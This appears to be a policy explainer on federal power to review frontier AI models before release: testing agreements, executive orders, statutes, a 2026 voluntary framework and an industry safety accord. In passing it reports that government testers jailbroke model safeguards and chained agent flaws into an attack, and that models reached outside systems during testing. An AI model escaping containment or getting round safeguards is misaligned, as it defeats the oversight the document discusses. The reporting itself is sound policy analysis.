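# Should Congress Expand Federal Power to Review Frontier AI Models?

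## What federal review of an AI model involves, and where legal power comes from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry, or work as an agent, carrying out a task on a computer step by step with little supervision. Developers build a frontier model by training a very large neural network on text, code and images. Few companies can pay for the computing power this takes. Those in the United States include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Chinese companies such as Z.ai build rival models. Laws and bills define "frontier model" differently, for instance by the computing power used in training or by what the model can do.

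Since 2024, the US government has tested some frontier AI models before release, by agreement with their developers. Congress has not passed a law specifically to let officials require such tests, delay a release or order a developer to change a model. Several bills before Congress in 2026 would change that.

Officials want to review frontier models before release because some of the models' capabilities help attackers as well as defenders. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes the case of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic itself decided to hold the model back from general release. It gave access to a select group of private organizations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some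 reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours. After an ordinary launch, anyone with an account can use a model. If the developer also publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can copy them and the release cannot be undone.

### The government's testers

A small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does much of the federal testing. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the department set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate industry. In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's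 *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

President Trump rescinded the Biden order on January 20, 2025, but the institute continued to operate. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it new tasks, none of which lets it compel a developer to do anything. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists tasks that include helping industry write voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security. The evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and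 biological and chemical weapons. CAISI was also to assess foreign models and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Even so, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

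On September 29, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, and CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work with developers still rests on voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Those agreements predate the change and carry the older name.

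Presidents and commerce secretaries made all of these changes, and their successors could reverse them in the same way. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes a news report that the administration was planning in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could soften or withhold findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president would bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

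### What happens in a review

Pre-release review starts when the developer gives testers temporary access to the unreleased model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Without them, testers can measure what the model is able to do, which may be much more than it will do for an ordinary customer. The 2026 agreements also allow testing on classified systems.

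Two NIST reports from late 2024, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, describe the tests in detail, though the models are long out of date. The American institute and its British counterpart put banks of questions to each model. They also gave it software tools and a task, such as a hacking challenge, and counted how often it succeeded. Scientists watched it work through problems in their own fields. The testers also tried to talk Claude out of its safeguards using known tricks, or "jailbreaks", and in most cases they succeeded. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped with the cyber tests of o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

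The tests did not produce a clear pass or fail. On 40 public hacking challenges, the American team found that o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best earlier model tested. The British team used a different set of 47 challenges and found that o1 solved 36% of the beginner-level tasks, against 46% for the best earlier model. In biology, Claude alone scored well below human experts on most question sets, but it sometimes beat them when the testers connected it to specialist software. The findings therefore depend on which tests the government runs, what tools it gives the model, and how long the testing lasts. NIST called both sets of findings preliminary, citing limited time and resources. An official who wanted to block a launch on such evidence would have to defend the choice of tests, tools and testing time.

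The testers then tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. In one case, CAISI combined several weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Anthropic also described security improvements that followed from CAISI's work, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). These are good results for a voluntary system, but they are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a request that made it give up a launch, because in these cases both sides wanted the same thing and the repair was easy.

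### Five powers and an invented example

People who argue about "oversight" of AI often have different powers in mind. It helps to separate five of them:

1. The power to see a model: to learn that it exists and to obtain the developer's information about it, such as safety test results and security measures.
2. The power to test it: to have government staff, or an outside body that the government approves, run their own experiments on the model.
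3. The power to stop it: to delay or forbid a release, or to suspend a model already in use.
4. The power to order changes: to make the developer alter the model or its safeguards.
5. The power to check the government: to have courts or Congress review what officials decided, and overturn it if they were wrong.

Licensing, which bars developers from releasing a model until an authority approves it, is a strong form of the power to stop. Under a power to delay, by contrast, a developer can release the model unless the government intervenes.

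Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model next Monday. Government testers, working under a voluntary agreement, find that with its safeguards off, the model can break into a water utility's control system and shut it down without human help. They ask for a month's delay so that utilities can repair the weakness. The developer declines because its engineers believe the safeguards will block such requests from the public, and because a competitor is about to launch a similar model anyway.

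The government tested this model only because the developer agreed, and the developer may refuse next time. Under the agreement, the testers cannot stop the launch or order the company to strengthen the safeguards. They can repeat the request, warn the utilities or ask the White House to pressure the company. Checks on the government are also weaker than they look. If the company gives in to private pressure, it has no formal order to challenge in court, and Congress may never hear what officials did. If the company refuses, the public may never learn that the testers objected.

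A milder version of this took place in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the government its plans for a new family of models. The government asked it to begin with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed, although it could have refused. It expected to release the models broadly within weeks.

### Why the example needs a statute

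A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. CAISI can sign agreements, run tests and publish guidance. But if its director wrote to the developer in the example and forbade the launch, the letter would have no legal force.

An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch. Such orders generally govern officials and agencies and affect private people only indirectly, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), which does research for Congress. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. An order can therefore apply to private companies if it rests on a suitable statute, but usually not otherwise. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models makes participation voluntary for developers.

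The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so. Justice Hugo Black's opinion, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*, held that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and added a framework that courts still use. Under it, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. An order to the developer in the example would probably fall into the uncertain category, since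 Congress has neither granted nor refused a general power over AI releases. The administration could cite national security, but Truman made that argument during a war and still lost.

Government lawyers would then search for an older statute with broad enough wording. Until 2024, they would have been helped by the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is unclear, and must work out for themselves what it means. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) traces this change to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act. Congress may still give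 an agency discretion, but it has to write that into the statute.

The major questions doctrine also requires an agency to show clear authorization from Congress when it asserts authority of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. A rule requiring federal approval for every frontier model would invite the same objection if it rested on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

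Legal scholars who have examined existing laws mostly doubt that they give the government enough authority to require review of AI models. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) deliberately searched broadly for laws that could support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced chips and models. Their short answer was "no", although they thought several laws could support parts of such a system. Ball and Frazier considered the narrower question of whether the president could make developers submit to vetting, and thought it unlikely. They are more doubtful than Bullock and colleagues about the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information for national defense.

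In June 2026, a month after Ball and Frazier wrote, the administration did make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote to govern what foreigners may obtain, not to decide whether a product is safe enough to launch in the United States. The government may therefore be able to use existing law to stop a particular model in some circumstances. But that law was not designed for the developer in the example, and both sides would have to guess how a court would rule.

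Congress could settle most of this in advance by statute. It could name the models covered and the agency responsible, set the evidence officials need and how many days they may delay a launch, and say which court hears appeals. The Constitution would still limit what the statute could authorize. Unlike the Biden order, a statute would survive a change of president. But AI changes quickly, and Congress is slow to fix a definition or deadline that turns out to be wrong.

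### The question before Congress

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) neutrally describes two options for Congress, which might keep the voluntary approach or decide that safety and security concerns warrant federal requirements to test certain models before release. It also lists ways the voluntary approach could fall short: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too brief to find the danger.

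There is a case for leaving the law as it is. Ball and Frazier argue that developers would probably accept two or three weeks of testing before release, because none of them wants to be the company that skipped the test before a wave of cyberattacks. If CAISI found a serious threat, CISA could use its existing money and powers to help likely victims prepare. This plan would require no new law, but it depends on developers continuing to agree to testing.

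Congress could grant some of these powers without the others. A legislator could support mandatory testing but oppose any power to delay a launch, believing that a public warning is enough. Another could accept a power to delay launches briefly, but only if a judge reviews each use within days.

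## The 2023 reporting rule and how far other existing laws reach

President Biden was the first to try to oversee frontier models using existing laws. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, he directed the commerce secretary to require reports from companies that were building or planning to build the most powerful models. He based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War and presidents at first used only for military production.

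According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report their training plans, who held their models' weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or interference. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws and dangerous abilities. Until NIST published guidance on such tests, a company had to report the results of any it had already run on topics such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so companies that had tested less had less to report.

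The reporting duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. A company can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so officials could learn of a model before anyone knew what it could do. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

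The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. Three days later, the Associated Press covered the new duty in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would tell BIS about any training run it planned for the next six months that would exceed the threshold. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

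Because the Act concerns supplies for national defense, BIS had to present questions about AI safety as questions about supply. It reasoned that makers of military equipment and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether American models were reliable and hard to attack. It justified the questions about biological weapons less directly, arguing that enemies might misuse the models and that officials needed to know whether the defense industry should prepare for that.

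Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether the order was legal, according to Bullock and colleagues' 2024 inventory of existing laws. Some argued that the Act exists to increase production and cannot support restrictions, others that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments weak. Safety testing is an ordinary part of making a sophisticated product, and BIS relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president gather information without declaring an emergency. BIS had already used it in 2018 to study suppliers of the C-17, a military aircraft, and spent more than ten pages of that study on physical security and cybersecurity.

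The critics had a better argument from history. BIS had mostly used section 705 for surveys of an industry at one moment, whereas the 2023 order required reports indefinitely. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he objected even to peacetime surveys, saying they would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

No court settled the matter. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and BIS had not yet finalized its rule. Section 705 remained law, so a later president could send a similar survey.

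### What the Act can and cannot do

The reporting rule let officials read about a model, but it is less clear whether section 705 also lets them test one. The section allows the president to inspect a company's "premises or property" as well as its records, and a government lawyer could argue that model weights are property. Ball and Frazier doubt that the Act lets officials demand a model. They read section 705 as a way to help carry out the rest of the Act, mainly by finding weak points in supply chains.

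Section 705 gives the government no power to stop a release or order a change. If a company had reported that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, BIS could have asked more questions.

Title I of the Act is more forceful. Under it, the president can make companies put certain contracts ahead of their other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Bullock and colleagues describe how officials might use these powers to create a partial licensing system, by giving scarce AI chips only to developers that met safety conditions or by ordering other developers to work on something else first. They call such a use unprecedented and unlikely. As of 2024, no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War, but officials used the contract power during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators made on the government's timetable.

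In July 2026, President Trump delegated authority under the Act to limit exports of recoverable critical minerals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delegates Defense Production Act Authority* (2026). This makes it harder to argue that the Act can only encourage production. But a court could accept this use of the Act and still reject using it to block the launch of an AI model, because limiting mineral exports keeps a scarce material available to American factories, while blocking a launch would not secure a supply of anything.

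The Act also came up in a dispute over a frontier model in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum to open its AI to unrestricted military use, and the Pentagon raised the Act as a way to force the company to comply, according to the Associated Press explainer *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). An official with the power to order changes to a model could therefore use that power to loosen restrictions as well as to tighten them. The legal basis for an order to loosen them is uncertain. Current regulations let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not make, and Anthropic could say that it does not make a model without its usual limits. A president might try to override those regulations, but Bullock and colleagues cite a dispute over whether the Act itself lets the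 government demand goods that a company does not normally provide.

Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Competing developers could use it to agree on safety standards, or even to pause training together. That would help developers that want to slow down but fear breaking competition law, though it would give officials no power over a developer that did not join.

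Section 708 has no expiry date, but section 705 and the main powers in Title I expire unless Congress renews the Act. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025. Congress then extended the Act, but Phillips (2026), in the Fox News article *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September 2026 that it would expire in December. If section 705 lapses, a president could not use it to order a new survey. Congress could use a renewal bill to specify whether the section covers AI models and whether inspection includes testing. Some critics want to narrow the Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention by expanding what counts as national defense.

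### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or its citizens. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden's 2023 order also used IEEPA, relying on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud-computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

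Besides gathering information, the government might be able to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to block some sales. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a president might forbid American developers to sell subscriptions abroad until their models had passed a safety evaluation. Developers would have at least two replies. They could argue that model weights fall under IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials", though it is unclear whether they do. They could also still launch in the United States, because IEEPA does not cover purely domestic sales.

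In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The ruling makes it harder to argue that "regulate" authorizes a testing program. An outright ban on foreign sales would be easier to defend, because the statute also uses the word "prohibit".

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in a war or national emergency, close or take control of certain devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids. The wording might cover many computers, though perhaps not servers that send their data through optical fiber. In theory, a president could use it to shut down a data center. According to Bullock and colleagues, no president has used it. Ball and Frazier expect courts to reject both this law and IEEPA as a basis for mandatory review.

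### Consumer protection, contracts and sector rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without a foreign customer or an emergency. It can demand confidential business information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It can also act against "unfair" practices, which are those that cause or are likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

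In most of its data-security cases, the FTC reached settlements that required companies to improve their security and accept outside audits. In several others, it made companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data. These deletions are the clearest precedent in the inventory for ordering a company to change or remove a model. But the FTC works case by case, and a company that refuses to settle can force it to prove its allegations.

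The legal test is also poorly suited to national security. If a criminal used a model to shut down a water utility, the FTC would have to argue that the developer had treated consumers unfairly by supplying the means. The FTC made a similar argument in 2019 against Devumi, a company that sold automated social media accounts, but those accounts had few honest uses, while a frontier model has many. Bullock and colleagues saw little sign in 2024 that the FTC wanted a wider role in AI safety.

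Federal purchasing could give officials more control over companies that want the government's business. A contract could require a developer to share information, submit to testing, fix a model or hold it back until a review was complete. Under the Procurement Act, courts have generally let presidents set contract conditions that bear a reasonably close relation to economical and efficient purchasing. Bullock and colleagues thought safety conditions would probably meet that standard.

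The president may not be able to use federal contracts to set conditions on a developer's public releases. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), a federal appeals court found that the Procurement Act probably did not let Biden require contractors' workers to get COVID-19 vaccines. A developer could make a similar objection if a contract for one product restricted what the developer sold to everyone else. It could also avoid the restriction by turning down the contract.

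Sector regulators, such as those for banking or energy, mostly regulate the organizations that use AI. Biden's order told agencies with authority over critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors and to work toward making safety guidelines mandatory for owners and operators. A regulator can make an operator repair a weak system or stop using a risky model if its statute allows, but it cannot use that power to delay the model's public release.

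### Whether existing law is enough

President Trump thinks the government already has the powers it needs. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on September 14, 2026, according to *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters story published by KSL. He added that his administration had stopped AI developers from doing harmful things, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

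He has a point about what happens in practice. The June 2026 export order made Anthropic suspend access to a model, and a developer that sells to the government has good reasons not to fight such an order. Old, broad laws also let a president respond to dangers that Congress did not foresee. But this kind of pressure works best when nobody goes to court, so the legal limits remain unclear. Phillips reports that experts warn Cold War-era tools have never been tested against frontier models.

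The claim about criminal power is weaker if the aim is prevention. Trump's June 2026 order directs prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted cybercrime under identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud laws, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Those laws mainly target people who misuse a model, usually after they have done so.

The developer in the earlier example plans to launch a model next Monday that can shut down a water utility. A survey like the one BIS proposed would give the company 30 days to answer. The FTC would need time to build a case. A contract would help only if it already contained the right clause. The president could perhaps block foreign sales under IEEPA before Monday, but American customers would still get the model.

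Officials could do more for the utilities. Ball and Frazier point out that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can draw on a response fund if its director finds that a specific, significant incident is likely to occur imminently. They think the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. The fund could pay for experts to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploited them. In the example, though, CISA would have only a week to help the utilities make repairs for which the testers had requested a month.

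## The 2026 voluntary review and the White House safety accord

Since no existing statute clearly lets officials demand a frontier model, the Trump administration set up a process in 2026 for asking developers to share theirs. The immediate cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from general release. On April 7, Anthropic announced that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

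Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. By early June it had added another 150 organizations, according to Fortune (2026). It also discussed the model's abilities with US officials. Anthropic chose the partners itself and decided how long their head start would last. But it expected other developers to reach the same capabilities soon, and some might not be as careful.

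### The draft order of May 2026

The White House drafted an executive order to make this kind of early access routine, and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign it on May 21. The White House canceled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The leaked draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

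Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. His adviser David Sacks and the chief executives Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk and Meta disputed reports that these calls had changed Trump's mind, saying they took place after he had decided not to sign, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

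Sacks reportedly passed on a fear, common in parts of the industry, that a voluntary review would turn into licensing. Companies also wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. An industry source told Axios that nobody had explained why the Treasury Department should lead work on AI security flaws. The source also asked whether a developer could share a model with allied governments during the American review.

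Other people close to the president wanted the government to do more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favored signing, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, and concluded from its collapse that voluntary review was the most this administration would accept. The Commerce Department proved them wrong in June, when it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

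### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The main change cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order. Section 3 concerns frontier models. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

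Section 3 first directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified benchmarking process to test how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials such as the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. CAISI has the most experience testing these models, but the order does not mention it. The lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST.

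The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreement with the developer.

The agencies then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets. The developer could also work with officials to choose trusted partners that would get early access to the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

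In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Section 3 does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it.

Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a promise never to require a license, because it only tells officials how to read section 3. Section 5 preserves any powers that agencies already have under statutes. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the June export order starkly contradicts the clause. The export order and the clause are hard to reconcile as policy, but the Commerce Department did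 not break the terms of the order containing section 3(c), because it was using a different law.

Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not rely on the 30-day limit in court.

In the earlier example, where testers find that a model can shut down a water utility, the order would help only if the developer had joined the process in time. The government could then have had access to the model for a month before anyone else received it, and utilities could have been among the trusted partners. But joining is voluntary, so a developer could still choose to launch on Monday instead.

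### The unpublished framework

The order left most practical details to the framework, which was due by August 1. On August 3, an official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, White House staff went over it with invited companies. Attendees included Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

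The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not require publication. By mid-October the administration had still not released the text, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could share a model under review with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Techdirt reported that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download and which a developer cannot recall once released.

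The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A foreign intelligence service could learn from them what American testers can detect, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But these reasons do not apply to rules about deadlines, confidentiality or appeals. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and points to export controls as a model. For decades the government has published the thresholds in those rules, such as encryption strength or chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A company can therefore tell whether a rule applies to its product.

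Secrecy may also reduce participation. Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the August briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

Much of that worry concerns the choice of trusted partners, because early access to a strong model has commercial value as well as security value. About 100 organizations had access by August, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the newest models to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding them from the Democrats. It gives no evidence that anyone has done this, but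 if an administration did, the public might not find out, because both the list of partners and the rules for choosing them can be kept secret.

Objections have come from across the political spectrum. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticized the decision. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

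### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The framework is secret, so the best public evidence of how the administration conducts a review is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6, which came before the framework was complete. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House office for science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

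The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners. OpenAI proposed names and the government responded, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees officials were approving access one customer at a time.

A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that in the company's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore judged that Sol fell below the "critical" level in its safety policy. The NSA's threshold was not due until August, so officials had no finished standard of their own when they decided that the model was too risky for a normal launch.

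CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. The company opened the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official rejected the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

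The official was right about the law, since the order did not require OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had made clear that it was waiting at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. The Center for American Progress sees that action as an implicit threat to every other developer.

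The threat may well have influenced OpenAI, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the company was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models were taken down. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stay on good terms with those officials. An outsider cannot tell how freely it agreed, because the government made a request and never had to issue a decision. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime".

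The time limit was just as unclear. De Mooy points out that nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when time ran out. The government took 13 days counting from the start of the preview, or at least 27 counting from OpenAI's first work with officials on the release. Under the order's wording, the 30 days would have ended on June 26, when the partners received the model. No limit would have applied to the delay that followed, so OpenAI could not have cited a deadline if CAISI had asked for another month.

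De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited delay, and explain the choice in writing. A developer could appeal to a different part of the government. The White House could have included all of this in the August framework without a new law, and perhaps it did include some.

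It is also hard to judge whether the delay did any good. Axios' account of the final tests does not describe what CAISI found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Days after Trump signed the order, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. OpenAI argued that limited access keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. A 13-day delay probably did little harm of this kind, but the harm would grow if each new model went through the same process.

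### The September accord and the December deadlines

Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. This added concern about how companies control models during development to the existing concern about how customers might use them after launch. The administration's next step addressed control during development. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

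The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and after deployment, and ensure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

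The accord is broader than the executive order in some ways. It covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyberattacks, and it applies while a model is still in training. But it does not provide for the government to see or test anything, and the auditors report to the company's board. If an auditor found a serious danger and the board ignored it, nothing in these four layers would bring the finding to officials.

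The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The commitments had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee,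 according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

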